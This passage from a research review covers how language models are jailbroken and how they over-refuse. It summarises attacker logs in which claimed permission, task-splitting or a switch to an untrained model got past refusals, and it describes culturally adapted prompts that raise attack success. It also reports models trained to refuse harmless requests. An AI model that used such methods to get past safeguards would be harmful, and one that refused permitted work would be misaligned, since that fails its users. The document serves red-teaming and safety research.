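Other models resisted for longer. Some would not test a company's systems without a link to the bug bounty program or a written agreement, and one refused to alter live systems even if the bounty was real. When another refused to look for flaws in an app, the attacker switched to a model without safety training, which complied. The logs thus give a more mixed picture than Talos' conclusion that safeguards accomplished little when they were triggered.

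A success rate can't be calculated from prompt logs like these. The logs come from people who made mistakes and left files behind, and attackers who gave up after a refusal may have left little to find. There is also no control condition, so nobody knows whether the models would have done the same work without a claim of permission. Some of the claims may have been true. Talos acknowledges that it often could not tell a security tester with a client from someone using that story to get past a refusal.

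The records are incomplete too. For one credential-theft operation, Talos recovered the instructions and the finished tools but no conversation. In another case, the surviving conversations do not link the AI to the tools used in the crime. Some successful methods also involved no persuasion. One group split its attacks into small tasks and described them in neutral terms, so no single request looked harmful.

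### Which models the studies tested

None of this work on harmful requests tested a model known to have had adversarial training like R2D2, CAT or LAT, though commercial developers may include attack prompts in their safety training without saying so. Zeng, Nguyen, Meincke, Franco and their colleagues attacked models as released, and the people in Talos' logs chose their own models. These studies show that persuasion gets past the ordinary safety training of many models and that Fable 5's training prevents most of it. The evidence on perturbation training is still the PAP results in the previous section, where the attack still succeeded on R2D2, CAT and LAT models.

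### Persuading a model of something false

Researchers have also studied whether a user can argue a model out of a correct answer. This is a separate problem from jailbreaking, where the model may correctly identify what the user wants and how dangerous it is. A model should refuse some requests whatever the argument, but it should change a wrong factual answer when a user gives a good argument against it. The two problems can occur together, as in the bulk email case, where the model accepted a doubtful claim about the recipients and then helped because of it.

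Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested models with multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and safety. They spent three turns arguing for a wrong answer if the model had answered correctly, and for the right answer if it had not. After the misleading arguments, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56% to 27% on the knowledge questions, but only from 85% to 75% on the safety questions.

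One study tested six persuasion techniques from the PAP catalogue and a seventh condition that only repeated the wrong answer. Repetition alone changed 76% of the seven open models' correct answers, and none of the six techniques changed more. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, repetition changed 32% of correct answers and appeals to evidence changed 41%. Much of the apparent persuasion in the smaller models is therefore deference to whatever the user asserts.

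### Training to resist and to accept

A developer could train the model to stand by its answers, but Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) argue in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* that it also needs to learn when to change them. In their method, persuasion-balanced training, two models discuss a trivia question, and the conversation branches into alternative continuations. Comparing the branches shows whether keeping or changing an answer led to the correct one. The model is then trained to prefer the better response, so it sees examples of both.

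They also trained one version only to resist persuasion and another only to accept it. Each did poorly at what it had not been trained to do. The balanced version became better at resisting misinformation and at keeping a correct answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it did best overall on a mixture of good and bad arguments.

Tan and colleagues later made a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using persuasive dialogues as training data. The table gives the share of correct answers the model abandoned after misleading arguments and the share of wrong answers it corrected after sound arguments.

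| Training | Safety: correct answers abandoned | Safety: wrong answers corrected | Knowledge: correct answers abandoned | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 94% | 72% | 97% | 99% |
| Resist only | 1% | 1% | 7% | 14% |
| Resist and accept | 14% | 70% | 74% | 89% |

The second model had nearly stopped responding to arguments of any kind, so it would look almost perfect on a test that measured only resistance. Training that teaches only resistance rewards this behavior because it includes no cases where the model should change its answer, and ignoring the user is easier than judging what the user says.

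Balanced training worked well on the safety questions but left the model easy to mislead about general knowledge, probably because the right answer to a safety question is also the safe one, so the model can often recognize it from the content. On a difficult knowledge question, the model has to know enough to tell a valid correction from a false one, and persuasion training does not teach it that knowledge.

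Both training studies tested only how models answered questions, not how they handled harmful requests. Applying the same idea to jailbreaks would mean training on persuasive harmful requests together with honest requests that give similar reasons, so that the model could not succeed by treating every stated reason as a trick. The honest examples would be harder to label than trivia, because a trivia question has a known answer, while the same claim to be a nurse or a security tester may be true in one conversation and false in the next.

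## Cultural framing and language

An attacker can sometimes get past a model's safety training without arguing for the request, just by asking in another language or setting the request in another country. Studies often report the two together as "multilingual" safety, but they can involve three separate changes.

A request can vary across cultures in its language, its setting or the harm involved. Suppose someone asks in English how to ride a city's trains without paying. Translating the question into Korean changes its language, and asking in English about the Seoul subway changes its setting, but the offense is still fare dodging. The harm itself can also change, because local law or custom sometimes decides whether there is any. *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) points out that some countries protect flag burning as free speech and others punish it. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and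 colleagues, 2026), a test covering ten countries, gives the milder example of a model that recommends red ink for name tags in South Korea, where this breaks a taboo.

Direct translation changes only a prompt's language, while cultural adaptation usually also changes the setting and often the harm involved. If adapted prompts succeed more often than English ones, that result alone does not show which change was responsible.

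### Keeping the structure and replacing the content

CAGE is a procedure for adapting English test prompts to another country. Kim and colleagues begin with published collections of harmful English requests. Several language models sort the requests into 53 types of harm, and the team keeps only the requests that all the models classify the same way.

A language model then rewrites each request around a list of the elements needed to express that type of harm, called a Semantic Mold. For many types, an act and a target are required, while the method and circumstances are optional. For example, a rumor that world leaders colonized Mars in 2023 becomes a rumor about [fake event] in [time]. Finally, a model fills the gaps with material from local laws, court decisions, news sites and online forums, and writes a fluent sentence in the target language. The mold fixes which elements a prompt contains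 but not how the sentence is built, so the attack's structure stays the same only loosely.

To test CAGE in Korean, the team compared it with three simpler methods, using 1,200 prompts for each. The first translated prompts literally, the second had GPT-4.1 adapt them using its own knowledge of Korea, and the third put hand-picked Korean names into fixed templates. The table gives success rates for the prompts without any added attack.

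| Model | Literal translation | GPT-4.1 adaptation | Templates | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 32.4% | 31.9% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.6% | 18.5% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.6% | 9.8% | 9.3% | 20.1% |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | 11.9% | 18.1% | 13.9% | 23.1% |

CAGE also did best on every model when the team combined the prompts with AutoDAN or TAP. Its average lead over literal translation was about 11 points for plain requests, 10 with AutoDAN and 6 with TAP.

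The team made 600 prompts for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and tried them on two sizes of Gemma 3. Averaged over the 12 categories of harm, the success rate was 9.5% for translated prompts and 23.5% for CAGE prompts on the 12-billion-parameter model, and 7.0% and 18.8% on the 27-billion-parameter model. CAGE prompts had the higher rate in every category on both models, but the size of the difference in any one category is uncertain because each had only about 50 prompts.

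CAGE prompts are more detailed than ordinary ones, which alone might explain their success. To check this, Kim and colleagues also wrote detailed English prompts set in the United States or elsewhere in the West. On Llama 3.1, added detail lowered the success rate in English from 16.7% to 8.6% but raised it in Korean from 32.4% to 43.8%. They conclude that the main weakness is a lack of cultural knowledge. They also note that detailed prompts succeeded more often in Korean than in English, by 35 points on Llama but by only 1 point on EXAONE, a model specialized in Korean.

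That comparison changes the language and the setting together, so it can't show that culture caused the gap. On Llama, even the less detailed prompts had a success rate about 16 points higher in Korean than in English. GPT-4.1 had also adapted those Korean prompts, so they already had some local content. Separating the two effects would have required English prompts about Korea and Korean prompts about the United States.

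### The four-language comparison

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, June 2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing translated and adapted prompts within the same language. The study applied the CAGE procedure to Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, with 500 pairs of prompts per language. Each pair contained a translation and a cultural adaptation of the same English request. The study tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with GPT-4.1 as judge.

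| Language | Translated, average ASR | Adapted, average ASR | Difference in points | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 | +2.8 to +14.8 |
| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 | +5.2 to +11.0 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 | +9.1 to +18.2 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 | +2.6 to +18.6 |

The adapted prompts succeeded more often in all 16 combinations of language and model, by 9.3 percentage points on average. With 500 prompts of each kind, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 points in a single combination, so the smallest differences are weak evidence on their own. The consistency across combinations is stronger evidence, although the 16 results are not independent, because all four models received the same prompts.

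Averaged over the models, adapted prompts did better in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. They did worse on misinformation in Korean (by 15.5 points), illegal activities in Khmer (9.2), sensitive information about organizations in Korean (3.0) and illegal activities in Japanese (1.5). Local detail can therefore make a request easier to refuse, as it did for Llama in English.

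Choi, Lim and Kim attribute the difference solely to cultural context. They had GPT-4.1 score each prompt's cultural depth from 0 to 3. Translated prompts averaged 0.17, and adapted ones averaged between 1.40 and 2.51, depending on the language. But the adapted prompts were also more plausible and expressed the intended harm more clearly. The contrast was greatest for toxic language in Japanese, where translated prompts scored 0.56 out of 5 for fit to the category and adapted ones scored 4.25. A model is unlikely to give a harmful answer to a prompt that barely asks for one. The original CAGE test was stricter because it translated English prompts that a model had already rewritten to include all the required elements. The four-language study seems to have translated the original requests instead.

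### Separating language from setting

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) ran the combinations missing from CAGE and found an effect in the opposite direction. Their test has 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. Of these, 670 refer to particular places, people or institutions, and each has four versions, in English or Korean and with an American or Korean setting. Native Korean speakers adapted them by hand, replacing each American reference with a comparable Korean one and keeping the attacker's aim. The other 565 have no local references and exist only in English and Korean.

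Instead of counting successes, Lee and colleagues calculate a risk score. Each task comes with up to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content, and a panel of three language models answers them for each reply. The questions have weights from 1 to 3 according to severity. A refusal scores zero, and any other reply scores

100 × (total weight of the questions answered yes) / (total weight of all the questions)

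If a task has three questions with weights 3, 2 and 1, a reply that contains only the harmful content covered by the last two questions scores 50.

Across 14 models, asking in Korean instead of English lowered the score by about 10 points on average. Moving the setting from the United States to Korea lowered it by about 4 points. On tasks without local references, asking in Korean lowered the score for 12 of the 14 models. When the questions were in English, a Korean setting lowered the score for all 14.

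Lee and colleagues had expected local settings to get past safeguards designed around Western examples, but this did not happen. One possible reason is that translation spoiled details that the prompts' tactics depended on. These tactics included role-play, disguises and emotional appeals, which experts had refined through repeated trials on American models. To test this explanation, the team removed the tactics and reduced each task to a request of one or two sentences. The average gap between the languages, now measured by the share of requests the models answered, shrank to 0.9 points.

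That small average combines opposite results. The five closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, still answered 4.5 points fewer requests in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea answered 6.0 points more. Two of the four Korean models also answered fewer requests in Korean, by 15.0 and 7.1 points, and the other two showed almost no difference. For the open models, Korean had appeared safer because translation weakened the attacks. The closed models seem to be more cautious when a request is in Korean, even when the attack keeps its force.

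This removes much of the conflict with CAGE, which tested small open models and used plain requests or attacks run directly on the Korean prompts. The results still disagree about the effect of setting. In the four-language study, adapting prompts while keeping them in Korean raised the success rate on all four models, but in *ROK-FORTRESS*, moving Korean prompts from an American to a Korean setting lowered the risk score on 11 of 14 models.

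The most likely explanation is that the two teams meant different things by adaptation. The *ROK-FORTRESS* translators swapped one named facility or agency for another and kept the same harm. CAGE fills its molds with new material from local law and news, so an adapted prompt may ask for something that the English one did not. Lee and colleagues give this as part of the reason their results differ from those of another Korean benchmark, which includes images. If so, local kinds of harm help an attacker more than local names, which help little. The studies also differ in their models, subjects and scoring, so this explanation has not had a clean test.

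### Inability or refusal

A low attack success rate in a language can mean that the model refused, or that it misunderstood the question or could not write a useful answer in that language. A developer who mistakes inability for refusal will think the model is safer than it is, and the apparent safety may disappear as the model gets better at the language.

Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026), in *IndicSafeEval*, rewrote 300 harmful questions with six persuasion techniques, mostly from the PAP catalogue, and used Google Translate to translate them into Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi. The 7,200 translated prompts therefore differed from the English versions in language but not in setting. Averaged over five open models, the attack success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, about 66% in Bengali, Marathi and English, and 58.6% in Punjabi.

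Mondal and colleagues attribute much of the lower attack success rate in Punjabi to models' weak command of the language. In one test, they gave a model Punjabi requests about illegal activity and told it to answer in English, and the success rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%. Since the requests were still in Punjabi, the model must often have understood them but given less harmful answers when it replied in Punjabi. The instruction could also have made the model less likely to refuse, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of writing ability.

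Their five-point scale gives more direct evidence. A score of 1 is a refusal, 2 a hint, 3 a partial answer, and 4 or 5 a successful attack. The table compares Punjabi with the language in which each model was most vulnerable.

| Model | Language | Successful attack | Refusal | Hint or partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hindi | 71.6% | 15.3% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Punjabi | 65.1% | 3.4% | 31.4% |
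| Gemma 3 4B | Bengali | 81.7% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Punjabi | 64.0% | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| Nanda 10B | Hindi | 68.3% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Nanda 10B | Punjabi | 23.2% | 55.0% | 21.8% |

Llama's results fit the explanation that weak ability in Punjabi lowers the success rate. Llama refused less often in Punjabi than in Hindi, and its success rate was lower only because more of its answers were incomplete. Gemma and Nanda fit less well, since refusals account for more than half of the drop on Gemma and most of it on Nanda. Nanda's developers trained it mainly on Hindi and English, so it may refuse more readily in languages it knows less well. Weak ability thus explains some of the low rates in Punjabi but not all of them. The scale also has no separate score for incoherent replies, so these go into one of the other groups.

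*XL-SafetyBench* uses a judge that separates refusals from irrelevant or incoherent replies, and reports the share of the latter as the neutral-safe rate. This rate was close to zero for the ten leading international models but often much higher for 27 models built for particular countries. Param2, an Indian model, gave harmful answers to 24.2% of attacks, a fairly low rate, but properly refused only 3.1%. The other 72.7% of its replies were irrelevant or incoherent. Sarvam-105B, also from India, gave harmful answers more often, to 34.7% of attacks, but properly refused 63.7%.

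Across the 27 models, the attack success rate and the neutral-safe rate had a correlation of −0.81, partly because a reply that counts toward one rate can't count toward the other. Seven of the country-specific models had attack success rates below 35%, but four of those gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

The studies differ in how much they can reveal about this problem:

| Study | What it records besides harmful answers | Can it tell inability from refusal? |
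|---|---|---|
| CAGE | No separate measure | No |
| Four-language study | No separate measure | No |
| *ROK-FORTRESS* | Refusals, and refusals of similar harmless requests | Partly |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Refusals, hints and partial answers | Partly |
| *XL-SafetyBench* | Refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies | Yes, as far as the judge is accurate |

In *ROK-FORTRESS*, models refused about 7 percentage points more often in Korean than in English. Some refused up to about twice as many harmless requests in Korean, which suggests general caution rather than better recognition of danger. With refusals excluded, 12 of the 14 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean. Those answers may have been deliberately careful or less capable, and the risk score cannot distinguish the two.

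The missing measure also matters for the four-language study, because if models misunderstood some translated prompts, their confused replies would count as safe and the adapted prompts would look more effective by comparison. But confusion cannot fully explain the Khmer results, because three of the four models gave harmful answers to about 60% or more of the translated prompts.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

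Kim and colleagues blame missing cultural knowledge for the weakness they found, but a model might also have the knowledge and fail to use it. *XL-SafetyBench* tests this with 200 local sensitivities, such as the Turkish view that throwing away bread is disrespectful. In the direct version, a user sends a short message about a plan that would break the custom. In the embedded version, the same plan is a minor detail in a longer request for help with something else. The ten international models pointed out the problem in 83.2% of direct messages but only 49.9% of embedded ones. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 scored similarly on the direct messages (84.9% and 83.9%), but GPT-5.4 scored 64.4% on the embedded ones and Grok 25.4%.

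Most of these models therefore have much of the knowledge but often don't apply it unprompted. The embedded requests are longer and have a different main task, so some of the drop may come from length or distraction. Language seems to matter little here. In seven countries, the models recognized almost the same share of embedded problems in English as in the local language, about 47.5% on average.

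A larger study of taboos reached a similar result. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Knowledge–Behavior Gap” in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One concerns green hats, which in China imply that a man's wife is unfaithful. For each taboo, the researchers asked models direct yes-or-no questions, such as whether a green hat is a suitable gift for a Chinese man. They also wrote ordinary requests in which a careless answer would break the taboo.

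The most detailed tests covered GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-8B in English, Chinese and Spanish. In 48.5% to 75.9% of cases, depending on the model and language, the model recognized the taboo when asked directly but broke it in practice. GPT-4o mini did this in 68.2% of cases in English, and in only 3.3% did it neither recognize nor respect the taboo.

These numbers probably overstate the models' knowledge of the taboos. By this count, GPT-4o mini recognized about 95% of the taboos in English, yet it answered only 76.1% of the direct questions correctly. Each taboo had more than three direct questions, so He and colleagues may have counted a taboo as recognized after a single correct answer. A stricter rule would move some cases from failure to act to lack of knowledge, but the gap would have to shrink a great deal before lack of knowledge became the main cause.

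He and colleagues also found that several models broke taboos less often when the country was culturally distant from the language of the question. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, a Korean setting similarly made English requests less successful. In both cases, an unfamiliar setting seems to make models more careful.

Fine-tuning on requests with hidden taboos reduced Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 67.5% to 22.0%. But its accuracy on direct questions fell from 75.6% to 69.0%, because it began to flag taboos where there were none. Adding questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, reduced these false positives.

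The green hat is a taboo rather than a dangerous request, so the right response is usually a warning and another suggestion, not a refusal. For harmful requests, the evidence is less direct, but it also counts against missing cultural knowledge as the main reason models fail. If adapted prompts worked because models lacked knowledge of Korea, EXAONE, which specializes in Korean, should be the least affected. But in the four-language study, adaptation raised the success rate of Korean prompts by 10.4 points on EXAONE and by only 2.8 on Llama. In the CAGE tests, EXAONE's rate almost doubled, from 11.9% for translated prompts to 23.1% for adapted ones. EXAONE can evidently answer harmful requests about Korea that its safety training did not prepare it to refuse.

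### Harms missing from the training list

Some local harms have no English original to translate. *XL-SafetyBench* gives the example of fraud involving *jeonse*, a Korean arrangement in which a tenant pays the landlord a large lump-sum deposit. A translated list of English requests would not include this fraud because it depends on Korea's housing system.

Adversarial training on perturbed inputs cannot add such a harm either, because each search aims at a harmful reply that the developer has already listed. Suppose the list includes a request about forging checks but none about *jeonse*. The search may find many suffixes or embedding shifts that get the model to explain check forgery, but it never looks for inputs that get it to explain *jeonse* fraud. A larger radius or a better optimizer would not change this. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the missing harm is a coverage error. Their method,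 distributional adversarial training (DAT), varies the prompts but still starts from a fixed list of harmful answers.

A model may still refuse a harm that is not on the list if it generalizes from similar ones, and *XL-SafetyBench* suggests that current models often do. Half of its subjects are the same in every country and half are specific to one. The ten international models gave harmful answers to 44.2% of attacks on the shared subjects and 45.3% on the local ones. This small gap understates the effect of local content, because the prompts on shared subjects also mentioned local banks, apps and laws. Still, a model that has learned to refuse several kinds of fraud can plausibly generalize to another kind, but not to avoiding red ink on a name tag, which resembles nothing in a list of crimes.

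None of these six studies tested a model known to have had adversarial training such as R2D2, CAT or LAT. The claim that such training protects less well against culturally adapted requests is therefore an inference from how the training works and from its weaker results on reworded English requests. Running the four-language study's paired prompts on one model with and without CAT would test this directly. If the inference is correct, CAT should reduce the success rate of the translated prompts more than that of the adapted ones. The test would also need the English originals, to show how much protection translation alone removes. It would need a count of incoherent replies too, in case CAT had merely made the model worse at Thai or Khmer.

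## When the framing changes the right answer

Adversarial training pairs every altered version of a request with a refusal. Refusing is right when the alteration is a gibberish suffix, which reveals nothing legitimate about who is asking or why. But a stated profession, purpose or country sometimes changes the right reply, as when a nurse asks about drug doses. Training a model to refuse all requests like these would therefore teach it some wrong refusals.

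### Requests that honest people also make

Mazeika and colleagues use the term "dual-intent" for requests that people could make for either benign or malicious reasons, and call them "a pervasive problem" in earlier tests of attacks. One example is code for encrypting files, which a developer may want for security software and a criminal for ransomware. Another is a question about modifying a virus, which they think plausibly comes from far more students and researchers than people who would misuse the answer.

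HarmBench describes several passes through the candidate requests to remove or alter those that people might well make for good reasons. This suits a test of attacks, because a harmful answer then nearly always counts as a failure. But it leaves out the requests that are hardest to judge, so a model that refused every question about encryption would not score any worse.

R2D2 and CAT each train models toward one fixed refusal for all harmful requests, and neither deliberately includes cases where a stated purpose makes that refusal wrong.

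### When to refuse

Suppose that an answer gives an honest user a benefit B, that the same answer to a malicious user causes harm H, and that a refusal is worth nothing to either. If a share q of the people who send the request are malicious, the average value of answering is

(1 − q) × B − q × H

This is negative, and the model should refuse, when q is greater than B / (B + H).

If the harm is 100 times the benefit, the model should refuse once the malicious share exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. With a malicious share of 0.5%, answering is worth 0.995B − 0.5B = 0.495B on average, so the model should answer. If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. At the same malicious share, answering loses about 4B on average, and the model should refuse even though 199 of every 200 people asking are honest. Developers can only estimate q and H, and for the most dangerous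 subjects a small error in q can reverse the decision.

H should include only the harm that the answer adds to what people can already find. One member of Mazeika's team searched Google for 20 requests from each of three test sets, and found answers to half of those from AdvBench, a widely used set, but to none of those from HarmBench's contextual set, where requests come with specific background material.

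A stated reason matters because it can change q. Suppose that 2% of the people asking are malicious and H is 100B, so the model should refuse the plain request. If 40% of the honest users say they are nurses and only 10% of the malicious ones do, the malicious share among those who say so is

(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.40) = 0.5%

and the model should answer them. If attackers learn that the claim works and all of them start making it, the share rises to 4.9% and the model should refuse again. A claim that costs nothing to make is therefore useful only while few attackers make it. The same is true of a claim to live where the activity in question is legal.

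A language model computes its reply from the text it receives, so if an honest user and a malicious one send identical text, it is equally likely to refuse either of them. Training on that text cannot change this. If training makes the model refuse 90% of the malicious users who send it, the model will also refuse 90% of the honest ones. Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, likewise note that identical text cannot reveal hidden intent, though a limited answer may still be safe and useful.

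### The price of broad refusal

A developer who cannot separate the two groups may train the model to refuse anything that looks risky. *XSTest* (2023) tests whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to blow up a balloon. It attributes these refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model reacts too strongly to particular words.

*MIXAT* reports how often models answered 250 of these harmless requests. It also uses 40 harmless requests that Xhonneux and colleagues wrote as commands, in the style of HarmBench's harmful requests.

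| Model and training | XSTest requests answered | Harmless commands answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, no added defense | 98.8% | 100% | 56.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 (released) | 33.6% | 30.0% | 56.1% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT (released) | 50.8% | 97.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, no added defense | 98.0% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT (retrained) | 48.4% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, no added defense | 98.8% | 100% | 81.1% |
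| Qwen2.5-32B, CAT (retrained) | 42.0% | 92.5% | 79.7% |

The trained models' XSTest rates are based on 250 requests and have a 95% margin of error of about ±6 points, so chance cannot explain drops this large. MixAT, which trains on persuasive rewordings, has the same kind of drawback.

Xhonneux and colleagues concluded from their tests with harmless commands that CAT avoids R2D2's over-refusal. The CAT-trained Zephyr model largely avoided it on those commands but still refused about half of the XSTest requests. The two sets probably measure different kinds of over-refusal. R2D2 refused even harmless commands such as "Tell me a story". The CAT model mostly answered such commands but still reacted to words that sound dangerous.

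### How over-refusal can look like robustness

Attack tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Researchers use tests of general ability to catch this, but Xhonneux and colleagues found that the usual procedure can miss it. Researchers normally run attacks with chat-format markers and MMLU without them, so a model that has learned to refuse in chats can still do well on MMLU. R2D2, for example, scored only 0.1 points below ordinary Zephyr. ARC, a set of science questions, is even less likely to expose refusals because researchers score it by comparing the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model never writes a reply.

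MT-Bench scores conversations and uses the chat format. R2D2 scored 6.0 on it, compared with 6.5 for a comparable Mistral model, and Mazeika and colleagues took this as a sign that adversarial training can preserve general performance. Xhonneux and colleagues point out that R2D2 can still look useful on such a test if the questions are phrased differently from the commands it learned to refuse.

A fairer check compares the rise in refusals on harmful requests with the rise on harmless ones. In the *MIXAT* tests, R2D2 reduced Zephyr's harmful answers to plain harmful requests by 77.5 percentage points, but it also reduced answers to XSTest's harmless requests by 65.2 points. CAT reduced them by 82.5 and 48 points. Both methods taught the model something about which requests are harmful, but much of R2D2's apparent gain came from refusing more requests of both kinds. The comparison somewhat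 understates both methods, because XSTest's harmless requests are designed to look harmful and the models would refuse fewer ordinary ones.

### Excessive invariance in image classifiers

Robustness training can itself produce wrong answers, as an earlier result on images shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied small changes that alter what an image shows but not the classifier's answer, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly robust models still classified it as a 3. They call this weakness excessive invariance. It arises when the perturbation set in the min-max objective is large enough to include images with a different correct label.

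One classifier that Tramèr and colleagues tested had a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter its correct answer. The researchers edited 50 images by hand within that limit to make them look like other digits, and had 40 people label a mixture of altered and unaltered images. The classifier agreed with the people on only 12% of the hand-edited images, and on roughly 60% of 100 images that an algorithm had altered. The guarantee held, but it often preserved a label that the changes had made wrong. Models trained against larger changes also agreed with people less often.

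A better measure of similarity would solve the problem if it always placed a 3 closer to other 3s than to any other digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the digits perfectly, because anyone who had it could give each image the label of its nearest labeled neighbor. For chat models, the equivalent measure would already have to separate the requests a model should answer from those it should refuse.

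The analogy fits CAT best when the radius is unlimited, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, because training then pairs any harmless request that the search reaches with a refusal. It fits R2D2 poorly, because every input in R2D2's set begins with the harmful request, so a refusal is almost always correct. Yet on Zephyr, R2D2 refused more harmless requests than CAT did, so its over-refusal must come mainly from how the model generalizes beyond its training examples. The analogy also fails for dual-intent requests, because people can't tell a user's purpose from an ambiguous request the way they could tell which digit an edited image showed.

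Language models can show a similar insensitivity without any known adversarial training. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models 50 programming problems after swapping words to reverse the task, such as "max" for "min". They ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problems. Only 54% failed, so the rest still solved the original problem. Some failures were probably ordinary mistakes, so the share that adapted to the change may be lower. When the researchers hid the function's name, which often describes the original task, about 66% failed. This suggests the models were partly following a familiar cue instead of the changed word, much as an over-refusing model reacts to a familiar phrase.

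### Paired examples

One way to reduce over-refusal is to train on pairs of requests that share a subject but differ in purpose. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built a test from similar groups of requests. Each of its 115 sets has a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. They ran the test on 20 models and used another model to grade the answers.

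On average, the models gave safe answers to all five wordings for 53% of the ambiguous requests and unsafe answers to all five for 21%. For the other 25%, the wording determined whether the answer was safe. These numbers are approximate, because the grader's harm ratings for ambiguous requests differed from the average human rating by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single person's ratings differed from the other raters' by 0.56.

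Uppaal and colleagues used the sets only for testing, so their results are stronger evidence that current models need such training than that it would work. The training would also have a built-in limit, because if a model learns to answer whenever the text gives a legitimate purpose, an attacker can copy the legitimate version. Training on pairs can still prevent refusals that depend only on alarming words, as in the balloon example, where the text makes the harmless meaning clear.

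### Partial answers

A model can also partly answer an ambiguous request. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They argue that training a model either to comply fully or to refuse makes it depend too much on the user's apparent intent. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered one technical question but refused a blunter request for the same information.

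Their method, safe-completion training, judges the answer instead. One grader scores its helpfulness and another its safety, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A detailed but dangerous answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety gets a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a safe general explanation might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Offering a safer alternative also counts as helpful.

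On ambiguous requests, GPT-5 gave safe answers 9 percentage points more often than o3, and its safe answers were also more helpful. The two models differ in many other ways, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in the safety method. The one trained with the new method was again safer on ambiguous requests. People who compared the two models' answers on illicit subjects rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the other's. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the controlled comparison is stronger evidence than the one between GPT-5 and o3.

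Under the refusal formula, a partial answer can be better than refusing. Suppose the harm H is 1,000 times the benefit B and 0.5% of users are malicious. A full answer then loses about 4B on average. A partial answer that keeps 60% of the benefit and 2% of the harm is worth 0.597B − 0.1B, or about 0.5B, so it is better than refusing. If it keeps 20% of the harm instead, it loses about 0.4B and the model should refuse.

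The safety of an answer therefore depends largely on what it leaves out, and making it less detailed may not be enough. Uppaal and colleagues found that 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous requests were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. When the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that, only 19% were unsafe. Models may give high-level answers mostly to the riskiest requests, which would make that approach look worse than it is. But a general explanation can still reveal a useful weak point or mechanism. GPT-5.4 often gave unsafe detail in its answers even though, when asked separately how to handle the same request, it chose a limited answer or a refusal.

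### Clarifying questions and outside checks

A model that is unsure can ask what the user wants the information for. This helps when an honest user has left out the purpose, and the reply may show that a less risky answer would do. But a malicious user can lie, and the model has only the text of the reply to judge by. Questions work better when a convincing answer requires knowledge that few attackers have, although such questions also shut out honest beginners.

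Checking a claim outside the conversation can distinguish users who send identical messages, because it adds information that the text lacks. A hospital could confirm that an account belongs to a nurse, or a company could confirm that it hired a security tester. Suppose again that 2% of the people asking are malicious, and that half of the honest users but only 1% of the malicious ones can pass the check. Then about 0.04% of those who pass are malicious, which is low enough to justify a full answer even when H is 1,000B.

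The other half of the honest users would still face the stricter rule, and they might include students, independent researchers and people in countries without a suitable register. The check also has to happen outside the chat, because an attacker can paste in a forged contract as easily as make a false claim. Confirming a user's location can establish which country's law applies, and confirming their job can make misuse less likely, but neither check shows what they will do with the answer.

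## Training on content instead of perturbations

If a model complies with persuasive requests because its training included only blunt ones, developers can add persuasive requests to the training data. Doing only this fixes one weakness but creates another. Methods that combine new wording with a search over embeddings do much better, but most of the attacks used to test them resemble the training data.

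### Persuasive rewordings alone

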